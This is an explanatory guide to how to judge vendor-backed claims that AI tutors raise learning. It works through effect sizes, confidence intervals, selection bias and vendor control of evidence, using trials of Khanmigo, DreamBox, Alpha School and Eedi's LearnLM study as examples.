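# How to judge claims that AI tutors improve learning when the vendor controls the evidence

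## What an AI tutoring claim says and who controls the evidence

An AI tutor is software that uses a language model, a program that composes text in reply to text, to teach or coach a student through conversation. Khanmigo, from the American non-profit Khan Academy, is probably the most prominent; *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) also describes Rori, which takes students through mathematics lessons over WhatsApp. Schools have had teaching software for decades, but most of it was practice software, which chooses the next problem, marks the answer and shows a prewritten hint. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, distinguish the two by their feedback. Practice software can mark an answer wrong but cannot discuss the mistake with the student, whereas a language model can, at close to zero cost per exchange. The two are often offered together, as Khanmigo is with Khan Academy's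 ordinary exercises, so a result for the combination does not show the effect of the tutor alone.

An AI tutor's vendor is the company or non-profit that makes or sells it, and vendors supply much of the evidence that tutors work. UNESCO (2023), writing before most AI tutors reached schools, reported that 7 percent of British education technology companies had run randomised trials. In a survey across 17 American states, only 11 percent of teachers and administrators had asked for peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. Research has grown since, but little of it is strong. Accelerate, a non-profit that commissions evaluations of classroom software, cites a Stanford review in *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). The review covered more than 800 papers on AI in schools, of which 20 gave strong evidence that the tool caused the change in learning.

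### Taking one claim apart

Suppose a vendor announces that "students using our tutor gained 0.25 standard deviations". That number would be convenient for the vendor because What Works Clearinghouse's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) labels any effect of 0.25 or more "substantively important", whether or not it is statistically significant. The glossary follows older rules of the US government's archive of education studies.

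The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out students' scores are. On a test with an average of 60 marks and an SD of 20, about two thirds of students score between 40 and 80. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of the tutored group and a comparison group, divided by the SD. If tutored students average 65 and the others 60, the effect size is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. A five-point difference gives a different effect size on a test with a different SD. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which children in a programme read 20 words a minute and other children read 15. The SD is 10, so the effect size is 0.5 SD. Without the SD, readers can't convert an effect size back into marks or work out what a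 child can now do.

The word "gained" can include progress that students would have made without the tutor. Say both groups began the term at 50 marks. The tutored students rose by 15 marks, or 0.75 SD, but the comparison students rose by 10 without the tutor. The tutor accounts for at most the remaining 5 marks, and only if the two groups would otherwise have progressed alike. A randomised trial makes that likely by assigning the tutor by chance, so that keen students do not end up mostly in one group.

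Chance still leaves some imbalance between the groups. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated trials, 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. With 100 students in each group, a measured effect of 0.25 SD has an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.53, which is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the vendor claims. With 400 in each group, the interval shrinks to about 0.11 to 0.39. Researchers planning a trial also calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size has a good chance, usually 80 percent, of detecting. It is about 0.4 SD with 100 students in each group and 0.2 SD with 400.

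Those sums assume that chance assigns students one by one. School trials often assign whole classes, grades or schools instead, known as clusters, because a teacher cannot easily give half a class a different lesson. Students who share a teacher tend to score alike, so each one adds less information. Take 200 students in eight classes of 25, and let a fifth of the variation in scores lie between classes. The standard correction divides the sample by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.2, or 5.8. That leaves the equivalent of about 34 students, and the interval around 0.25 SD widens to roughly −0.4 to 0.9. (Adjusting for earlier test scores narrows it, often by a good deal.)

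A trial with more students can give a less precise estimate. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, randomised individual students in English schools to Medly, a tutor for the GCSE science exams that students there take at about 16. With 644 students at the end, they estimated an effect of 0.33 SD, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.48. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a wider interval, 0.03 to 0.49, from a trial in Sierra Leone. That trial enrolled 1,763 students, but they were grouped in 48 classrooms.

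A reader should first find out whether the tutor was off during the test that produced the 0.25, and then whether the test was independent, meaning that neither the vendor nor the study's authors wrote it or tailored it to the product. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment with 452 programming students in Munich. Students with AI help did better on a 90-minute exercise than students without it, but showed no greater learning on a supervised test without help.

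The length of the study also matters. Harrison and colleagues gave students about half an hour a week for four weeks to revise one topic their teachers had already covered. Even a real effect in a study like this can be a poor guide to a year's progress.

The size of an effect also depends on which students are counted. Suppose 100 students get the tutor and only 50 ever open it. If it adds 10 marks for those 50 and nothing for the rest, the average gain over all 100 is 5 marks, or 0.25 SD. This is the effect of assignment (researchers call it intent-to-treat). Dividing it by 0.5, the share of students who used the tutor, gives the effect of use (treatment-on-the-treated), which is 10 marks, or 0.5 SD. The division is valid only if the tutor had no effect on students who never opened it and the comparison students had no access to it. *Estimation and Identification of the Complier Average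 Causal Effect Parameter* (Institute of Education Sciences, 2009) rightly notes that the effect of assignment may understate what a programme did for the students who received it. But a school that buys the tutor for everyone will get a result nearer the effect of assignment. The score gap between heavy users and the comparison group measures neither effect, because students chose how much to use the tutor.

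Researchers can make all these decisions before or after they see the scores. A preregistration is a dated public record, made before the results are known, of what a study will measure and how. The attached analysis plan specifies the statistical calculations. Researchers may amend the record later, but the American Economic Association's RCT Registry keeps the old and new wording side by side.

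### Where a vendor can shape the result

A vendor can skew a result without being dishonest. Rebecca Wolf, a Johns Hopkins researcher who compared vendors' studies with independent ones, told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report in 2019 that she suspected some fraud, but not across the board. Developers believe in their products and want studies that show them at their best. A vendor running its own study has at least nine opportunities to skew the result.

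1. Choice of schools. The company approaches schools that already like the product and have enough working tablets, because a trial anywhere else would mostly measure the tablets.
2. Product version. Engineers fix faults as the trial turns them up, so the version behind the result is not quite the one schools will buy. Harrison and colleagues call this a "moving intervention", and both Khanmigo and Google's Gemini changed partway through trials.
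3. Training and support. The company sends its own people to train teachers and sort out logins, which is good service and may not come with an ordinary subscription.
4. Comparison group. The company compares the tutor with whatever other classes were doing and overlooks the extra half-hour of practice a week that came with the tutor.
5. Test. Its staff write questions on the topics the tutor teaches, since those are what the tutored students studied, and students who spent the term on other topics fall behind.
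6. Usage data. The vendor holds the logs and decides what counts as "using" the tutor, and its staff may settle on a proper dose only after seeing where the scores rise.
7. Analysis. An analyst drops students who left the programme early, on the reasonable ground that they hardly received it, while the comparison group keeps its own strugglers. The reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described just such a study at a 2019 conference, according to The Hechinger Report.
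8. Decision to publish. Every trial has flaws, and they look worse when the result disappoints. Wolf's guess was that vendors tend to relabel an unsuccessful trial as a "pilot" and leave it in a drawer, as The Hechinger Report told it.
9. Press summary. The company's enthusiasm outruns its own researchers' caution. The mathematics platform Eedi announced "exploratory research" on AI tutoring under human supervision, and in the same release its chief executive called it "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely match one-to-one teaching.

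A vendor can still choose which result to emphasise, even when it has given up all other control over the evidence. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder wrote about a trial that his organisation had neither designed nor run. He emphasised the effect of 0.14 SD for students who stayed in the programme all year, rather than the effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD for all students assigned to it.

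### Degrees of control

Vendors hold these decisions in very different combinations. The table runs from most control to least.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who designs and analyses | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor reports its own usage data | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Vendor-run trial | Vendor | Vendor, perhaps with a hired testing firm | Vendor |
| Vendor-funded study | Vendor | Outside evaluator | Depends on the contract |
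| Third party commissions a study and the vendor agrees to take part | Foundation or government | Outside evaluator | Funder or evaluator |
| Vendor only supplies the product | Foundation or government | Outside researchers | Outside researchers |

Only the last two arrangements are strictly independent, meaning that the vendor neither pays for the study nor has a say over its design, analysis or publication. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) grouped vendor-run and vendor-funded studies together and found that their effects averaged 1.7 times those of independent studies of the same programmes.

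Vendors use the word "independent" more loosely. Third Space Learning's *What Educate Ventures Research Independent Evaluation Found About High-Impact AI Maths Tutoring* presents an outside firm's review of Skye, the company's AI tutor. It reports that the share of questions answered correctly rose from 34 to 92 percent. Those figures come from short quizzes inside Skye at the start and end of each session, with no comparison group. The company does not state who paid for the review, but regardless of the funder, it is an analysis of the vendor's usage data and belongs near the top of the table.

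Accelerate fits the fourth row. It pays research partners to evaluate products, secured each vendor's agreement before anyone knew the results, and has promised to publish a synopsis of every study, including those with disappointing results. But it selected vendors whose products were already in schools, and its evaluators compare users with similar non-users instead of assigning students at random. An independent study can therefore have a weaker design than a vendor's own randomised trial, so a reader has to judge independence and design separately.

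The Khanmigo trial is closest to the bottom row. Foundations and research councils paid for it, while Khan Academy explained the platform, helped set up the partnership with the school district and coordinated the agreement that gave the researchers its data. Even a vendor that doesn't fund a study may hold the only record of who used the tutor and how much, in which case the researchers depend on it for part of their findings.

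Who funds a study, who can access its data and who has the right to publish are therefore separate questions. Medicine has more experience of this than education. CONSORT (2025), the checklist for reporting randomised trials, has one item for data sharing and another for funding, which covers the funder's role as well as its money. EQUATOR Network's *5a. Funding*, which explains the funding item, cites evidence that the role may matter more than the money. Industry-funded trials exaggerated effects by about 5 percent on average, which could be due to chance. In trials at high risk of influence from the funder, the exaggeration was 12 percent, with an interval of 3 to 19. The two intervals overlap, though, and EQUATOR treats the question as open. *Shining a light on industry collaboration* (Rasmussen and Lundh, 2018) reports that some company-funded trials did separate funding from control,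 with academics who controlled the database, did their own statistics and were free to publish.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for medical trials with industry involvement, all approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 86 percent of those agreements allowed the company to at least review the paper and sometimes to block it. When a trial was published in a journal, the article left out the agreement about three times in four. Percentages from drug trials that old shouldn't be applied to AI tutors, but when a report doesn't mention publication rights, a reader still can't assume that the researchers had them and should ask for the contract terms.

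### The order of the checks

The first question is which students the figure covers, because even a good test can't correct a figure that describes only the students who took to the tutor. The next questions are what the comparison group was doing, what else was introduced with the tutor, and who wrote the test. The trial's registration then shows whether the researchers made those choices before or after they saw the scores. If the claim holds up, the next step is to compare it with trials run without the vendor and with the record of online schooling, including virtual schools, whose students take all or nearly all their lessons online, usually from home. Estimating how much to take off the vendor's figure is worthwhile only after these checks.

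## Claims based on the students who used the tutor most

The most common vendor claim is that students who used the product as recommended learned more. Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023) makes a typical version of this claim about MAP Accelerator, practice software that works alongside the MAP test, which many American schools give two or three times a year. Students who practised for at least 30 minutes a week in 2021–22 exceeded their projected growth by 26 to 38 percent, depending on their grade. There is no particular reason to doubt the figure, but students were not randomly assigned to practise for 30 minutes, and those who manage it week after week tend to differ from other students.

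Suppose a school gives 1,000 students an AI tutor that has no effect on learning, and 50 of them reach the vendor's threshold of 30 minutes a week. Those 50 also do their homework and ask questions in class, and they would have gained 0.30 SD more than the other 950 that year without any tutor. Comparing the two groups therefore makes the tutor appear to raise learning by 0.30 SD. In a randomised trial, the comparison group would contain about as many such students, so the estimated effect of being assigned the tutor would be near zero.

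A bigger sample doesn't remove the bias. With 1,000 students, the 95 percent interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.02 to 0.58. With 100,000 students, 5,000 of them above the threshold, it shrinks to between 0.27 and 0.33, even though the tutor does nothing. Adjusting for earlier test scores removes the bias only to the extent that the keen students were already ahead. If they started level with their classmates and then pulled away, the adjustment changes nothing. Vendors also like to show that gains rise steadily with each extra ten minutes of use, but gains would rise that way here too if keenness rose steadily with use.

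### The 5 percent problem

Fifty in 1,000 is a realistic share. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt of the XQ Institute examined how many students makers of mathematics software included in their advertised results. Khan Academy's researchers had reported an effect of 0.26 SD from a study of 99 school districts, but only for students who used the program as recommended, who were 4.7 percent of the total. Holt found similar claims for i-Ready (0.22 SD) and IXL (0.14 SD), and wrote that the share of students included in such results is similarly low and usually appears in a footnote, if the vendor reports it at all.

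If Khan Academy's software caused the whole 0.26 SD gain and the other students gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be 0.26 × 0.047, or about 0.01 SD. That estimate is probably too low, since students who practise for 15 minutes a week may well get some benefit. Low usage alone can't prove Holt's statement that the other 95 percent "see minimal gains, if any".

Holt doesn't think vendors are clearly at fault when students don't use their products, any more than a drug company is when patients don't take their pills. That is fair, and a vendor can reasonably say what its product does for students who use it. But comparing heavy users with everyone else doesn't establish what the product did for the heavy users.

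### How DreamBox's 2.5 points became 7.5

*Optimizing AI's Role in K-12 Education* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites a Harvard study of DreamBox, another mathematics practice program. According to the memo, students who used DreamBox for 20 minutes a week improved their MAP scores by 2.5 points, and those who used it for 60 minutes improved by 7.5.

The memo's source is *Harvard Study Suggests DreamBox Math Impact on Student Learning Outcomes*, a web page from DreamBox's owner, Discovery Education. The 7.5 on that page is a forecast. Discovery Education multiplied 2.5 by three, reasoning that gains had risen in a straight line with use. It also wrote "points" in one paragraph and "percentile point" in another. For a student in the middle of the group, 7.5 percentile points is about 0.19 SD, but 7.5 points on the MAP test itself would be about 0.5 SD, because the scores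 of the students in the study had an SD of roughly 15 points.

Harvard's Center for Education Policy Research (2016) studied DreamBox use among nearly 3,000 students a year in Howard County, Maryland, and in Rocketship's charter schools in California. DreamBox recommended 60 to 90 minutes a week. Students averaged 35 to 44 minutes in the weeks when they used it, and they used it in only 13 to 17 weeks of the year. Each hour of lessons was associated with extra growth on the MAP test of 0.005 standard deviations (SD) in Howard County and 0.012 SD at Rocketship. At the average of seven or eight hours a year, that comes to 0.036 SD in Howard County and 0.097 SD at Rocketship.

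The researchers worried that these slopes partly measured motivation, so they tried two other comparisons. In Howard County, the district rather than the students decided which schools got DreamBox. The researchers matched students in classrooms that used it with similar students in schools without it, and found a difference of 0.048 SD on MAP and 0.042 SD on the state test. They also compared the same students across semesters, and again found faster growth when students used DreamBox more. Their technical appendix describes the evidence as "encouraging but not definitive", while the project's web page, Center for Education Policy Research's *DreamBox Learning Achievement Growth*, describes it as "encouraging but mixed".

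DreamBox Learning was less reserved in a press release. It quoted its chief executive as saying that average students who used the program for about an hour a week "could end the year performing near the 60th percentile", and that the report "validates" DreamBox's approach.

The forecast isn't absurd in percentile points. An earlier randomized study at Rocketship found a gain of 5.5 percentile points after an average of 21.8 hours, and at that rate 30 hours would give about 7.6. But few students in the Harvard study put in 30 hours, so 0.05 SD is a better estimate of what adopting DreamBox did for ordinary classes in Howard County.

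### Alpha School's growth multiples

Alpha School is a chain of private schools where students learn the core subjects from software in about two hours a day. The school claims on its website that its students "grow 2.6 times faster than peers" on MAP tests.

The "peers" are a national norm from NWEA, which makes the test and publishes the typical growth for a student's grade, subject and starting score. 2 Hour Learning's *2X Learning*, from a company affiliated with Alpha, defines double growth as twice that number of points. This is better than comparing Alpha's students with a flat national average, but a multiple doesn't show how much anyone learned. A student who gains 25 points where 10 is typical and one who gains 5 where 2 is typical have both grown 2.5 times as fast as the norm, but the first gained 15 points more than is typical and the second only 3. Typical growth shrinks as students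 get older, so the same extra learning produces a bigger multiple in higher grades. NWEA (2023) warns against "simplistic translations of gains to months of instruction" for much the same reason.

Average growth also depends on which students the average includes. Alpha School's *Student Growth Summary Report* (2025) counts growth only for students who took the test in both autumn and spring, which excludes anyone who left during the year.

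Selection begins before students use the tutor. Dan Meyer reports in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* that tuition generally runs from $40,000 to $75,000 a year, applicants spend a trial day at the school, and Alpha looks for children who are "coachable". Meyer, who works at the curriculum company Amplify, asked Alpha about its selection process and got no reply.

A parent at the school offered a defence in a comment under *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, a critical essay by a public-school teacher in Colorado. The parent's daughter started at the 97th percentile in mathematics and gained 17 points by winter, while other children with her starting score typically gained 7. The parent argued that selection could explain the 97th percentile but not the faster growth. Comparing growth does answer the objection that the school simply enrols high scorers, but selection could still explain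 the faster growth. The norm matches students on their starting score but not on their parents' involvement or their willingness to work, which can also affect growth. The 50 keen students in the example above also grew faster than classmates with the same starting scores.

It is also unclear whether AI had much to do with the 2.6 multiple. According to the Colorado teacher, who drew on a parent's detailed review of the school, that figure dates from a period when Alpha relied mainly on ordinary practice software such as IXL and on rewards for hard work. After Alpha brought in its own AI platform, the multiples in the next mid-year results were about 2.5 in mathematics and 2.8 in reading, by the teacher's rough average. The school's co-founder seems to partly agree that AI was not the main cause. Alpha School's *Fall 2025 Academic Talk* (2025) quotes his recipe as "Ten percent technology.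 Ninety percent motivation."

When a podcast host raised the selection problem with Alpha's other founder, MacKenzie Price, she pointed to the free schools Alpha was opening. One of them, Unbound Academy, is an online charter school in Arizona that must accept students without Alpha's admissions filters. Meyer reports that it forecast 60 percent proficiency in mathematics for its first year, 2025–26, but reached 10 percent, against 34 percent statewide. In English it forecast 65 percent and reached 28 percent, against 42 percent statewide. This isn't a clean test of the software, because Unbound teaches online, without Alpha's campuses, and as Meyer allows, its students may have arrived further behind than it expected. A school can also have fast growth and low proficiency at once. Still, Price offered the free schools as evidence, and Unbound's scores don't support the idea that Alpha's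 results come from its software rather than its selection of students.

### Comparing students with themselves

One way to account for keen students is to compare each student with his or her own earlier record. Khan Academy's 2023 report did this and found that students who increased their use of MAP Accelerator from one year to the next also grew faster. Khan Academy concluded that individual factors like motivation could not simply explain the result. The method accounts for motivation that stays the same from year to year, but not for a student becoming keener or moving to a better teacher who also insists on practice.

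In *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), Taryn Eames and colleagues, including Khan Academy's head of efficacy research, Bogdan Yamkovenko, followed around 200,000 students across hundreds of districts. They relied on haphazard differences in how much classrooms practised, rather than on which students chose to practise more. They found that an hour of practice on Khan Academy, without an AI tutor, added an average of 0.0047 SD on MAP. At that rate, half an hour a week over a 36-week school year, or 18 hours, would add about 0.08 SD. The earlier Khan Academy study reported 0.26 SD for students who met the same half-hour target. Those students will have averaged somewhat more than 18 hours, but at the later study's rate they would have needed about 55 hours to reach 0.26 SD. Much of the gap is probably due to selection.

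### The Khanmigo trial

Philip Oreopoulos, who also co-wrote the paper, and Nina Low then tested Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in a randomised trial. The trial ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. This gave 53 clusters, each one grade in one school, of which 28 got the programme and 25 did not.

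The other grades carried on as before, which in most schools included practice software. In the comparison sessions, four schools used only practice software, ten mixed it with teaching and worksheets, and four used no software. Waggle was the most common program, and some teachers used IXL, Zearn or DeltaMath.

Khan Academy supplied the usage records but did not fund the study. The money came from the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and the research network J-PAL. The test scores came from the district, which gives MAP to all its students anyway, so the estimated effect on scores did not depend on the vendor's data.

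Oreopoulos and Low also kept counting students after they left the remedial programme. Students left when their scores rose far enough, and by the last term about two in five of those in the study were no longer in the programme. Excluding them would have removed the students whom the programme had helped most and made the tutored group look worse than it was.

Assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.062 SD a year (interval roughly −0.01 to 0.13). The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.084 SD in the second (interval from just above zero to 0.16). Students averaged 5.7 hours of practice in the first year and 10.8 in the second, so a larger effect in the second year makes sense, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

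The hours counted all practice, and students used the tutor for only a small part of it. For the second year, the researchers matched students' messages to Khanmigo with their exercise logs. Of 563 students, 96 percent sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. A tutor ought to be most useful after a mistake, yet when an exercise session included one, the median student messaged Khanmigo just 17 percent of the time.

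Most messages contained little mathematics. About 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13 percent were requests for the answer or replies like "idk". Another 9 percent were off-topic, including requests for jokes and essays. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The bare answers are hard to interpret, as Oreopoulos and Low point out, because a tutor that keeps asking questions will get a lot of short answers even from students who are thinking.

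The trial's estimated effect of 0.084 SD is within the range expected from 10.8 hours of practice on Khan Academy without AI. At the average rate that Eames and colleagues found, that much practice would raise scores by about 0.05 SD. At the rate in their more efficient classrooms, 0.0086 SD an hour, it would raise them by 0.09 SD. Oreopoulos and Low write, "Nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it." The interval around the estimate is wide enough that Khanmigo may have contributed modestly or not at all.

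Oreopoulos and Low also compared students within the tutored group. Those who mastered more skills improved faster, but chatting more was not linked to faster improvement once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. This comparison has all the weaknesses of the vendors' comparisons of students by usage, and the researchers treat it as descriptive.

### From 0.08 to 0.14

In the post described earlier, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasised 0.14 SD, the researchers' estimate for a full year of participation in the second year. He also gave the 0.06 and 0.08 figures and acknowledged that students had used Khanmigo infrequently.

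The effect of using the programme is calculated by dividing the effect of being assigned to it by the share of students who took part. In the second year, assigned students spent an average of 61 percent of their terms in the programme, so the effect of use is 0.084 ÷ 0.61, or about 0.14 SD. The paper's own regression gives 0.142. The division assumes that the other 39 percent of students, who had left, gained nothing.

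The estimate of 0.14 SD assumes that the 39 percent of students not in the programme gained nothing from it. But some of them had used Khan Academy earlier in the year and may have kept some benefit. If the 39 percent gained half as much as the students still in the programme, the effect of participation falls to 0.084 ÷ (0.61 + 0.195), or 0.10 SD. If they gained just as much, it is 0.084 SD. Oreopoulos and Low therefore treat the participation estimate as an upper bound if students keep the benefits after they leave. Dividing by 0.61 also widens the interval around 0.14, which runs from about 0.01 to 0.28.

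| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 0.06 SD | How much did a year's assignment to the programme raise scores, averaged over both years and counting students who left? |
| 0.08 SD | How much did it raise them in the second year, when students practised nearly twice as much? |
| 0.14 SD | How much would a full second year in the programme raise a student's score, if students who left gained nothing? |

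The 0.14 estimate is still not a 5 percent figure. It rests on random assignment, and students left the programme because they had improved, not because they had ignored the software. A district that gives each vacated place to another struggling student could reasonably use 0.14 to estimate what a filled place achieves. It needs 0.06 or 0.08 if it wants to know how the average score of everyone it enrols will change.

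Khan described the number incorrectly when he wrote that the researchers had "isolated only the students who stayed" and compared them with the control group. When the researchers did restrict the sample to students still in the programme, the effect per term was 0.039 SD, against 0.040 for everyone. Khan also suggested that 0.14 might have been higher if the students who left had stayed and kept improving. That is possible, but the division already attributes the whole measured effect to the students who remained, and any benefit kept by those who left would lower the figure.

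Khan's main argument concerns the control group. Fourteen of the 18 schools used other software in their comparison sessions, so the trial mostly compared Khan Academy with tools that districts already have. Khan calls this a much higher bar than a comparison with nothing, which is reasonable, because if Waggle and IXL help students at all, Khan Academy's advantage over no software would be larger than its advantage over them. But 0.06, 0.08 and 0.14 all come from the same comparison with the same classes, so the argument suggests that each of them understates the effect against no software. It doesn't give a reason to prefer the largest. And a district that already pays for Waggle and is thinking of switching needs to know the advantage over Waggle, which requires no upward adjustment.

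Khan expects better results from a redesign that makes Khanmigo part of practice instead of something students have to open. In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy set the tutor to open by default, but the researchers could not detect any change in how often students wrote to it. The fuller redesign came after the trial ended. Chalkbeat reports that in a separate experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues built their own program with a chatbot that appeared unprompted. Students who had the chatbot were slightly more likely to answer similar questions correctly without help a week later, but the estimate is imprecise.

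### When students barely log on

Hamilton County got its students to do about half an hour of practice a week by putting it in a compulsory session with a teacher present. Setting time aside is not always enough. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI reading tutor in two American districts, the first using it after school and the second during the school day. Students were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week, and the provider said that students typically began to benefit at 30 minutes a week. Students working on their own averaged 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second, and about 39 and 47 percent of them, respectively, never used the tutor.

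The researchers tested whether a human helper would get students to use the tutor more. They randomly assigned some students a helper who encouraged them and sorted out technical problems but did not teach reading. Students with a helper used the tutor about one minute more a week in the first district and 4.4 minutes more in the second, and reading scores did not improve. Every student in the study had access to the AI tutor, so the trial can't show whether it teaches reading. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, lead author Carly Robinson said, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

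Among the students working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education. A vendor that compared users with non-users in these districts could have reported that its users read better, but they would have read better before they started using the tutor. A school that hears such a claim should ask the vendor what share of students with access used the tutor as much as recommended, and how those students were doing beforehand.

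## What the tutor was compared with and what came with it

Even a figure that counts every student measures a difference between two groups, so it depends on what the comparison group did. Suppose students spend an extra half-hour a week with an AI tutor and then average 65 marks on a test with an SD of 20. The table compares that result with the results of five invented groups.

| What the comparison students did | Their average | Effect of the tutor |
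|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lessons only | 60 | 0.25 SD |
| Ordinary lessons and an extra half-hour of worksheets | 62 | 0.15 SD |
| Ordinary lessons and an extra half-hour of practice software | 63 | 0.10 SD |
| The same product for half an hour, with the AI switched off | 64 | 0.05 SD |
| Half an hour with a human tutor | 67 | −0.10 SD |

The tutored students learned the same amount in every row. A school with no mathematics software could use the first row if it can schedule the extra half-hour. A school that already assigns practice software needs the third row, and a school deciding whether to pay more for the AI version of a product it owns needs the fourth.

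Real trials often mix these comparisons together. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Maths-Whizz, practice software for primary schools, with 10,369 pupils in 63 schools. Pupils were meant to use it for 45 to 60 minutes a week on top of their usual mathematics lessons. They averaged 32 minutes and made about one extra month's progress, according to the Education Endowment Foundation, the English charity that commissioned the trial. That gain may well be worthwhile, but some of it could have come from spending an extra half hour a week on mathematics of any kind. In Oreopoulos and Low's Tennessee trial, by contrast, the comparison classes also had remedial sessions, so the trial did not mix the effect of Khanmigo with that of extra time.

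Comparing an AI tutor with a human one can be misleading, because evidence about human tutoring is easily taken as evidence about software. Schools Week reported that when England's Department for Education announced a pilot of AI tutoring tools, it cited the Education Endowment Foundation's research on one-to-one tuition. The foundation's head said that evidence on AI tutoring was still "in its infancy".

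*AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment in December 2026, directly compared Khan Academy's AI tutor with one-to-one help from a teacher and with web search with its AI features off. Students aged 16 to 18 were randomly assigned one of the three and worked on hard problems in two 20-minute rounds. According to a Xinhua story carried by 东方财富网 as *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), the AI may have helped students keep trying, but teachers did more to help them master the problems. The analysis covered answers from only 149 students.

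### Extras that arrive with the tutor

Along with the tutor, a vendor may lend tablets, train teachers, pay an adult to monitor the room and persuade the school to schedule an extra session. If the comparison classes don't get these extras, the measured effect includes their effects as well as the tutor's. The result is still useful to a school that will receive the same package, but it is a poor basis for a claim about AI.

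A trial with more arms can separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of what comes with it. Suppose a vendor supplies an AI tutor with a monitored session, and researchers randomise students to four groups. Average marks are 60 with neither, 63 with the session alone, 61 with the tutor alone, and 66 with both. With an SD of 20, a trial comparing the full package with nothing would find a gain of 0.30 SD. But the session alone produces half of that gain, and a school that bought the tutor without a monitor would get 0.05 SD. The reading trial by Robinson and colleagues lacked the two groups without the tutor.

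How teachers use the software can also matter. Eedi, the British mathematics platform, ran a two-year trial of its practice software in which most control schools already used another platform, and Eedi's students still finished 0.30 SD ahead. Craig Barton, Eedi's head of education, writes in *AI in Education #7* that another trial found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. He attributes the difference to teachers. In the successful trial, they used Eedi's data in their lessons, for example by starting class with the homework question that most students had missed. In the other, only 33 percent of teachers used Eedi in the classroom. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the fact, and nobody randomised how teachers used the data.

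Eedi's trial for 2026–27 can measure the effect of Eedi as a whole, but not how much of it comes from the AI conversations. According to the trial's J-PAL registration, *Bridging the Gap*, about 5,900 students in 236 classes are due to take part. Teachers in the Eedi group also receive emails with teaching tips and summaries of their students' work, which the registration specifies are not separately randomised.

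Some planned trials have better comparison groups. *EEF launches three landmark studies* (Education Endowment Foundation, 2026) describes a science trial in which students will revise with an ordinary AI assistant, with that assistant's guided mode, or without AI. Comparing the first two groups will isolate the effect of the guidance. Students will take a test without AI one to two weeks later.

### The 2025 Eedi and Google trial

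*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. Google and Eedi staff ran the trial on Eedi's platform with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools.

The researchers first randomly assigned 91 students to prewritten hints and 74 to tutoring by text chat. Then, each time one of those 74 got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform randomly assigned them either a human tutor working alone or a human tutor supervising LearnLM. The same 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. When supervising, they could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it.

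| Students who answered correctly | Hint | Human alone | Supervised LearnLM | LearnLM minus human, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 (−1.7 to +5.4) |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 (−1.4 to +12.4) |

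In the headline of its press release, Eedi claimed that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "Outperforms Human-Only Support". This claim rests on the last row. A reader commenting on Barton's post *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* objected that the intervals for the two groups overlap. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether the groups differ, but the interval for the difference also includes zero. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that supervised LearnLM was better. That is decent evidence that it was better but weak evidence of how much, and it comes from the most favourable of three outcomes.

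The last row also leaves out students who did not start the next unit on the same day. It covers 75 percent of the human tutors' sessions but only 70 percent of LearnLM's. Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that conversations with supervised AI ran longer on average, so perhaps fewer of the slower students reached the next unit. Raising LearnLM's coverage to 75 percent would add about 20 sessions. If the students in those sessions had got the next question right 40 percent of the time, LearnLM's advantage would shrink from 5.5 points to about 4.

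Eedi also announced that the AI had doubled the human tutor's impact, because supervised LearnLM beat the hints by 10 points and human tutors beat them by about 5. But the interval for the human tutors' advantage runs from −0.7 to 9.7 points, so the true ratio of the two advantages could be close to one or far above two.

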